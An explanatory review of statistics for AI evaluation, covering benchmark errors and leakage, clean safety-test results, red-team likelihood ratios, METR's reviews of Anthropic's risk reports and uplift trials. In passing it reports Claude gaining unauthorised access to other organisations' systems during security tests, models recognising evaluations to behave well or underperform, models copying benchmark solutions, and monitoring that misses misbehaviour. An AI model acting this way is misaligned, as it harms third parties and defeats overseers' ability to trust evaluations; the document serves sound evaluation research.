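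Generalised accuracy is the predicted success rate averaged over the whole estimated population of items. Suppose an AI model's ability is 1 and the standard deviation of item difficulty is 2. The model has a 73% chance of answering an average item correctly, 27% for an item one standard deviation harder, and 95% for an item one standard deviation easier. Its generalised accuracy is about 65%.

Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. The usual standard error was much too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from which items were chosen,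 which is irrelevant if the items are fixed.

The fitted statistical models also estimate properties of the questions. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were poor predictors of difficulty for AI. Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard had the same average score of roughly 83% but differed in consistency. Models tended to get the same word problems about simple tables right or wrong each time, but their answers varied more from run to run when they judged whether an argument was logically valid.

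The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, for instance that item difficulty follows a bell curve. NIST says evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. The benefit is small when comparing two models, since Mandujano Reyes shows that a mixed model reproduces Miller's paired and clustered standard errors.

### Small and uneven samples

Mixed models are more useful when data are scarce or unevenly spread. A single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so evaluators may have fewer than 20 results for each test. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for such cases. The software fits mixed models with several levels, in which runs belong to items, items to benchmarks and benchmarks to domains such as coding. The estimate for each benchmark uses some information from the others in its domain.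 The method is Bayesian, so it requires a starting assumption about plausible scores.

In one demonstration of the HiBayES software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Averaging over all the items gives about 78%, mainly because there are more reasoning items. HiBayES estimated overall performance to be about midway between the two domains, with a wide interval. The midpoint is a better summary if coding and reasoning are equally important, which is a judgement about what "overall" should mean. A simple average of the two percentages gives almost the same answer as HiBayES. On four large benchmarks, HiBayES and standard statistical tests showed similar differences between Claude and GPT-4o.

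The third demonstration is better evidence for HiBayES. It used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts at each. The agents solved most tasks either every time or never. An ordinary model in which success rates cluster around one value fits such data badly. Luettgau and colleagues got a better fit with a "beta-binomial" version, in which each task has its own success rate. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same on a mathematics competition and another agent benchmark. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later compared four methods. It found that multilevel models' estimates of the effect of longer reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of a common alternative, the cluster bootstrap.

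HiBayES (Luettgau and colleagues) treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule needs caution because a small test produces wide intervals, and a wide interval can easily contain a narrow one even if the models differ considerably. It is safer to calculate an interval for the difference between the two models.

### Errors that more items do not cure

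A standard error measures only random error. If faulty items lower a score by 5 points, increasing the number of items from 500 to 50,000 cuts the standard error from 2 points to 0.2, but the score is still 5 points too low.

Leaked answers are one such error. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description never mentioned, but GPT-5.2's reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used one of its models to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model reproduced one description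 and its fix from the problem's identification number alone.

This is good evidence that leakage happened, but not of how many points leakage added to scores. The effect on rankings may also be small if every model has seen the same material. *BenchMarker* (2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found 47% of the items in one of them, TruthfulQA, online. Removing the items it found online did not change the ranking of models, but removing badly written items did.

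Faulty items usually lower scores. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark). Some tests accepted only one way of writing a correct fix, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If all the faulty problems were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

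OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and audited it a few months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated review flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, and human reviewers flagged 249. If all 200 were impossible, no model could have scored above 72.6%, so at least one model must have passed some of them to reach 80.3%. It may have had leaked knowledge or guessed well, or the faults may not have made those tasks impossible. The Decoder reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

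Audits in other fields have found widely varying error rates. *Jais 3* (2026) removed 5.3% of 69,168 items from Arabic benchmarks, with rates ranging from 0.6% on a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% on a medical one. In about half of the removed items, the official answer appeared to be wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 apparent failures on three physics benchmarks and attributed only four to the models and the rest to errors in the questions or the grading. On the physics part of another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, corrections raised two leading models' scores from about 47% to between 76% and 79%. These corrected scores may be slightly too high, since a review of failures misses wrong answers that the grader accepted.

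Faults in one benchmark can also spread to others. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks contained wrong answers copied from two popular older ones, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. Agreement between benchmarks that share wrong answers is weaker evidence than it appears.

When scores are close to 100%, faulty items can outweigh real differences between models. Corrected scores on the three physics benchmarks were between 84.8% and 94.6%, which leaves few items that could separate a good model from a better one. A model that scores 97% on 500 items misses only 15. If ten of those have wrong answer keys, most of the gap between 97% and a perfect score comes from errors in the benchmark. The standard error also shrinks near 100%, to 0.8 points in this example, so the score looks more precise even though it is less informative.

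### Claims that a benchmark can support

Benchmarks work best for comparing models on the same items, with the same harness, prompts and tools, because many faults then affect both models alike. Suppose 25 of the 95 items that both models missed in the worked example are faulty. Removing them raises the scores from 70% and 73% to 73.7% and 76.8%, but the gap grows only from 3.0 to 3.2 points. Faults can still distort the gap if one model has been exposed to more of the answers, or if the grader rejects one model's style of correct answer.

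Claims about a fixed level of ability are weaker, since they depend on any faults in the benchmark and on how the test was set up. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a safety policy that treats a score above 25% as a cause for concern. If the margin of error is several points, it makes little sense to call a model harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%.

Benchmarks are poor evidence of effects in the world, as with the claim about laboratory novices. A score also counts all failures equally, whether an agent returns a file in the wrong format or deletes a company's database. The Princeton researchers point out that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person checks but not for an agent that works alone.

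## Safety tests that find nothing wrong

A safety test has a clean result when no harmful output appears. The usual standard error is useless here because it is zero whenever the observed rate of harmful outputs is zero, whether the evaluator tried ten prompts or ten thousand.

### The rule of three

If a model gives harmful answers to a proportion $p$ of prompts of a certain kind, the chance that $n$ independent prompts produce no harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

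$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983, in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. For a model that refuses all of them, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. The true rate could also be zero. Every model that refuses all 520 requests gets the same bound, so readers need other information to judge how far below it a model's true rate is likely to be.

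### Common harms and rare harms

To find the likelihood ratio of a clean result, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares an elevated harm rate $p_1$ with an acceptable rate $p_0$. A model with the elevated rate passes all $n$ prompts with probability $(1-p_1)^n$, and one with the acceptable rate does so with probability $(1-p_0)^n$. Dividing one by the other gives

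$$\text{LR}_{\text{clean}} = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

A ratio below 1 favours the acceptable rate. Kaur sets $p_0$ at half of $p_1$ because the most commonly claimed improvement in safety reports is a 50% reduction. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.073, so a reader who began at even odds would put the probability of elevated risk at 7%. With an elevated rate of 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 0.974 and the probability falls only to 49%, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts 95% of the time.

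If exactly one prompt produces harm, the ratio is

$$\text{LR}_{\text{one harm}} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-1}$$

The table applies both formulas to 520 prompts, again for a reader who starts at 50%.

| Elevated rate | Ratio for a clean result | Ratio for one observed harm | Probability of elevated risk after a clean result | Probability after one observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
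| 1 in 100 | 0.073 | 0.15 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.974 | 1.95 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 | 50% | 67% |

The top row contains a surprise: one harmful answer is evidence for the safer hypothesis. A model with a rate of 1 in 100 would produce about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate between two and three, so a single one fits the lower rate better. (If the answer contained usable instructions for a weapon, the developer would still have a serious problem.)

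A clean result and one observed harm are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the rate of harm is about 1 in 750. The clean result is stronger evidence when harm is more common than that, and weaker when it is rarer. At 1 in 10,000, one observed harm carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result on a logarithmic scale. The rate at which the two are equally strong is lower for larger tests, at about 1 in 144,000 with 100,000 prompts.

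In the table, the ratio for one observed harm never exceeds 2 because the elevated rate is only twice the acceptable one. If the elevated rate were 1 in 10,000 and the acceptable rate a hundredth of that, one observed harm would have a ratio of about 95, but a clean result would still have a ratio of 0.95. The ratio for a clean result would be about the same even if the comparison were with a perfectly safe model, so 520 clean prompts are poor evidence about a harm this rare, whatever acceptable rate is chosen.

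Evaluators sometimes want to know whether a model can produce a certain output at all. Finding one such output and reproducing it is almost conclusive evidence that it can. A clean result, where the test finds no such output, is very weak evidence that it can't, because a model that can produce the output may do so very rarely. Kaur warns against concluding from this that clean results are worthless as evidence about how often harm occurs, which is a different question.

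### The evidential ceiling

A larger test helps, but rarer harms require proportionally more prompts. To cut the odds of elevated risk tenfold, an evaluator needs 458 prompts with no harmful response at a harm rate of 1 in 100, about 4,600 at 1 in 1,000 and about 46,000 at 1 in 10,000.

The number of prompts an evaluator can run therefore limits how strong the evidence from a clean result can be. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can cut the odds about 148-fold at a rate of 1 in 10,000, but only 1.6-fold at 1 in 100,000 and 1.05-fold at 1 in a million. At rates below about 1 in 72,000, it can't halve them. Nobody has good measurements of how often models give catastrophic help with weapons, so Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger falls below this rate. For dangers that might, she recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

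Reanalysing the same answers cannot raise the limit on how strongly a test that finds nothing wrong can support a claim of safety. A stricter grader that also counts borderline answers as harmful can make testing easier, because borderline answers are more common. But the evaluator then needs a reason to believe that a model that gives few borderline answers also gives few catastrophic ones.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts at even odds that a model has elevated risk, and considers releasing such a model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should approve the model only if the evidence cuts those odds at least 100-fold. If a model with elevated risk fails on 1 in 100 prompts, that takes 915 prompts without a failure. If it fails on 1 in 10,000, it takes about 92,000.

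Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is even harder. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%.

### Prompts that are not independent

The formulas treat every prompt as a fresh chance for the model to fail. In practice, evaluators write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will often refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

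$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers within it. If AdvBench's prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 274 independent ones, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1% instead of 0.58%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model. A clean result also hides the correlation, because all the answers are the same. The evaluator has to estimate it from other data, such as the answers of a model that sometimes fails.

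Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response, a rate of about 1.2% with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card didn't report how many of those were harmful. That number would have been more useful, because users receive individual responses. Among nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count of harms and an exact number of trials, and found no information about correlation.

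In a red-team campaign, an expert may send a hundred messages and adjust each one in light of the last. Together, those messages count as one trial, and a second trial requires someone else to start again from the beginning.

Test prompts may also differ from the requests a model receives in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other but 0.057 with the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attackers' requests. But if a model's failures all occur on prompts unlike those in the test, no number of clean results can set an upper limit on how often it fails.

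According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic cautions that a model may handle a user's first message well but respond badly by the fifth. Anthropic also points out that a model can do well on some safety tests by refusing every question about suicide, although refusing to engage with a person in crisis is a failure.

Safeguards can also be missing outside the test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for eleven months, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on these chats. Even if a test had found no problems with the filters, it would not have been evidence that the chats were protected.

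### Red teaming and positive controls

Red-team reports often give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced harmful output. An evaluator needs two rates to calculate a likelihood ratio: $q_1$, the chance that the procedure finds harm in an unsafe model, and $q_0$, the chance that it finds apparent harm in a safe one. The ratio is $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$ if the procedure finds no harm and $q_1/q_0$ if it does.

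A safe model can appear to fail if, for example, the grader counts every answer on a dangerous topic as harmful, even answers found in any encyclopaedia. The table shows, with invented rates, how much this matters.

| Success rate on unsafe models | Success rate on safe models | Ratio for a failed campaign | Ratio for a successful campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 1.06 |
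| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 0.70 | 300 |

The top three procedures all succeed against 90% of unsafe models. If the first fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, as much as they would after 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The second would have to fail in more than five independent campaigns to have the same effect. The third provides no evidence, because its result is equally likely for safe and unsafe models. The procedure in the bottom row has a low success rate, so a clean result from it is weak evidence of safety, although a success is very strong evidence that the model is unsafe.

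To estimate $q_1$, evaluators can run the procedure on a positive control, a model that definitely has the dangerous ability or behaviour. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. $q_0$ is harder to measure because it requires a model that is definitely safe. An evaluator who can only put an upper limit on $q_0$ can still calculate the minimum strength of the evidence from a failed campaign.

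Searches of past records can also miss the problems they are meant to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This larger search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

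Finding the four known cases again is a useful but weak check on the search. A search that catches only 47% of cases would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also occurred in tests built by the same outside company, so the search could be poor at finding other kinds of incidents.

### Elicitation gaps

An elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluator got from a model and the best a determined user could get. Because of these gaps, SecureBio treats most scores as lower limits on ability and considers a negative finding only as good as the elicitation behind it.

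The strength of the evidence from a failed test depends on that effort. If a model without the ability always fails the test, the likelihood ratio for a failure is $1-q_1$, where $q_1$ is now the chance that the evaluator's methods would bring out the ability in a model that has it. If $q_1$ is 95%, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 5%. If $q_1$ is 50%, the probability falls only to 33%. Adding items doesn't solve this problem, because the same missing tool or unsuitable setting can cause failure on all of them.

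### Tests that a model recognises

Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would in ordinary use. A model could refuse requests it would otherwise accept, or perform below its real ability. This is the most serious threat to the independence assumption, because one decision by the model can affect its answers to every prompt.

If an unsafe model has a 30% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout, it has at least a 30% chance of a clean result, however long the test is. A safe model has at most a 100% chance, so the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe cannot fall below 0.3. A reader who starts with a 50% probability that the model is unsafe therefore cannot get below 23% after a clean result, whether the test has 520 prompts or five million.

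A positive control can make a test look more sensitive than it is if the control model behaves normally but the model under test recognises that it is being evaluated. SecureBio considers such recognition an increasingly important source of uncertainty and says nobody has conclusively solved the problem.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers now use clean test results as part of much larger arguments for safety. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. (A misaligned model acts on goals that its developers did not intend.) The February rating was "very low", and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. A few observed failures therefore raised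 the risk rating despite all the tests that found nothing wrong.

Most of the eight main claims in Anthropic's argument concern what the models can do, what they are inclined to do and what would stop them. Anthropic argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to cause harm covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The evidence for the claim about unnoticed misalignment includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause trouble, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

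Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

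Their best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

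The most damaging criticism is that the tests might not detect a higher risk. If a more dangerous model would have produced much the same results, their likelihood ratio is close to 1, and they should hardly change anyone's mind. The argument from limited capabilities is more convincing for these models, but it depends on good elicitation and weakens as models improve.

METR's earlier reviews were similar. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted a low risk rating partly because the models had limited capabilities, and warned that the evaluations could miss misaligned reasoning. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened Anthropic's assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident because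 the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the risk that models could automate research and development. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. That evidence included a small survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing response as negative. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

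Six days after the October review, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for its planned stock market listing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The filing supports METR's doubts about the monitoring, though it is not a reply to METR, and companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such documents.

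## Randomised trials of people using AI

An uplift study compares people who have access to a model with people who don't, and the comparison is fair only if the two groups were alike to begin with.

### What random assignment adds

Suppose half of a company's staff are skilled and finish 60% of their tasks on time, the other half finish 30%, and an AI tool changes neither rate. If 80% of the skilled staff choose to use the tool and only 20% of the others do, users will finish 54% of their tasks on time and non-users 36%, an 18-point gap that the tool did not cause. If a coin toss decides who gets the tool, each group will have about the same share of skilled staff, and any remaining gap will be due to chance. The coin toss also tends to balance differences that nobody measured, such as motivation.

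A trial's result is an average, so if AI helped half the participants and hindered the other half equally, the trial would show no effect. The result also may not hold for other people, tasks or models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which sets out 33 guidelines, therefore recommends a standard form for claims. The form includes the population, task, kind of access, effect with its interval, comparison and period, and a statement that any wider claim needs more evidence.

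Three trials show how much those details vary. Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial with novices. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) tested whether chatbots help people in the UK judge medical symptoms. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) timed programmers working on their own projects.

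| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 laboratory novices | Internet plus mid-2025 models from three companies, or internet alone | Success in all three core tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 UK adults | GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or people's usual methods | Naming a relevant medical condition | Odds 1.76 times as high without AI (1.45 to 2.13) |
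| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers, 246 tasks | AI allowed (mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet) or forbidden | Time to finish a task | 19% longer with AI (2% to 39% longer) |

None of the three found a benefit on these outcomes, and in two of them people did worse with AI.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, the organisation behind the novice trial, gave participants only goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, and left them to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The models ran without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the lack of benefit. Participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who assessed their samples did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples.

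The AI group made some progress that the main outcome does not capture. They succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and they had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks. However, the results for these steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, and the analysis was exploratory. These results are reasonable evidence that the models helped people get started, but poor evidence that they helped people finish.

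Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with the models grew less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them grew more convinced that the models would have helped.

Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with the models and 12% without. Results from computer-based tests are in the same direction as these forecasts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies and lists a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for the 57 people in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, who used several of the same models. The laboratory and computer-based findings are compatible because novices in a laboratory have to carry out the model's answer, whereas those at a computer can often just submit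 it.

### Members of the public with medical questions

Bean and colleagues gave each participant one or two of ten written cases, such as a student with a sudden and severe headache. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions. The researchers registered their plan in advance and collected 600 answers in each of four groups. Three groups used one model each, and people in the fourth did whatever they would normally do at home, mostly searching the web or relying on what they knew.

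The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

| | Model alone | Model in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relevant condition | 94.9% | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model | Below 34.5% |
| The right course of action | 56.3% | – | Below 44.2% |

The odds in the control group imply that at most about 48% of its answers named a relevant condition, which is still much better than people with a model did. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action. The significance tests treat the 600 answers in a group as independent, although most people gave two. Even the largest possible correction for this would leave a clear difference in naming conditions.

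The table shows that relevant conditions were lost at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full case, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary information. People then picked out relevant suggestions only slightly better than they would have by choosing at random. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, and people listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant.

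The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a case, and someone in real pain may describe it better and try harder. The models are also from 2024. But these limits affect the size of the gap more than the main lesson, which is that the 94.9% figure measures what a model can do with a doctor's summary of the case, and patients don't usually have one.

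### Experienced software developers

Becker and colleagues at METR randomised tasks instead of people. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed on each one. This design gets a lot of information from 16 people because it compares each developer's work with and without AI.

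The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, so a survey of them would have got even the direction of the effect wrong. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The interval only just excludes zero and corresponds to a P value of roughly 0.03, so the slowdown is only suggestive under the guidelines' threshold of 0.005. The trial is much stronger evidence against the time savings that the experts predicted, which lie far outside the interval. It also measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, since developers could ignore the tools. These developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, so they probably needed less help than most. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five,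 evidence against six and unclear evidence for the other ten.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider these results unreliable, partly because an increasing number of developers declined to take part rather than do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

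Randomisation can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. The missing tasks and developers are probably the ones for which AI saves the most time, so METR thinks the real saving is larger than its estimates. Some developers also abandoned tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks in that group. This is a more serious fault, because it makes the tasks completed without AI different from those completed with AI allowed.

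A November 2026 pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them each eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design is a good way to measure progress from one model to another, but it can't show how either model compares with working without AI, which was the original question.

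### Threats that AI makes worse

Trials of drugs and teaching methods have many of the same weaknesses, but AI aggravates some of them. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies, only one of whom worked at an AI company. The interviewees discussed 16 studies and did not expect three of them ever to be made public, for commercial or security reasons.

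**Control groups that use AI anyway.** Almost anyone in a control group can open a chatbot, whereas patients in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 20%, and 30% of the control group secretly use it and benefit equally. The control group's success rate becomes 13%, and the apparent gain shrinks from ten percentage points to seven. Researchers can block AI services, as Active Site did, and can also offer an amnesty at the end to people who admit to breaking the rules. Excluding those people from the analysis is risky, because they may differ from the rest in skill or motivation. The guidelines recommend that the main analysis keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, and that a second analysis estimate the effect on people who followed the rules.

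As AI spreads through search engines and office software, a control group blocked from using it resembles fewer and fewer real workers. Paskov and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which tools the AI is meant to replace.

**Models that change during the study.** One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches some participants before others, people in the same group receive different treatments. The guidelines advise researchers to fix the version. Active Site instead added new models as they came out, so its trial better matched what real users had that summer, but its result can't be attributed to any single model.

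**Uneven skill.** A person who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one today and much more after six months of practice. A trial can therefore measure how much AI helps people now, while a regulator may want to know how much the same model will help once people have learned to use it. Training everyone beforehand narrows this gap, though Active Site's four-hour course evidently didn't close it. The guidelines also suggest measuring skill before the trial and balancing it between the groups. Testing whether skill changes the effect requires about four times as many participants as the main comparison.

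AI can raise a score without improving the work. Some earlier studies of programmers counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and found gains of 14% to 51%. But AI may write longer code for the same function, and a developer may split one change into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having developers define their tasks before random assignment. Even so, some developers in METR's second experiment reported that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had AI. For written work, the guidelines recommend graders who don't know which group produced it, since fluent prose can hide weak reasoning. Active Site's trial was less vulnerable to this problem because it measured physical outcomes, such as whether cells stayed alive.

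Participants also inevitably know whether they have AI. Those without it may get discouraged, which makes AI look more useful than it is, or try harder to prove themselves, which makes it look less useful.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group, or arm, depends on the success rates that researchers expect without AI ($p_0$) and with it ($p_1$):

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

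The value of $z_{\alpha}$ comes from the significance threshold, and is 1.96 for a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and 2.81 for 0.005. For 80% power, $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84. Detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20% at the 0.05 threshold therefore takes

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.09+0.16)}{0.10^2} \approx 196$$

people in each arm. At 0.005 it takes about 333. If 30% of the control group use AI, as in the example above, the 196 becomes about 440.

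Few uplift studies are that large. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size with two equal arms has about a 32% chance of detecting the same rise at the 0.05 threshold and a 9% chance at 0.005. Two earlier laboratory studies had only eight and ten participants.

Trials need even more participants when successes are rare. Active Site's trial had about 76 people in each arm. Detecting a doubling of the control group's success rate would have taken about 320 in each arm, or 540 at the stricter threshold.

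The guidelines justify the stricter threshold by arguing that false alarms in a young field set bad precedents, though they allow a looser one for direct replications and for very large studies registered in advance. The argument is convincing for claims that a product makes workers more productive, but weaker for claims about danger, where missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. A trial with 196 people in each arm has an 80% chance of detecting the rise at 0.05 but only a 50% chance at 0.005. The guidelines also recommend reporting effect sizes with intervals and treating P values as a matter of degree, which is more useful for safety questions than either threshold. If the interval includes a doubling of success, the trial has not shown that the model is harmless.

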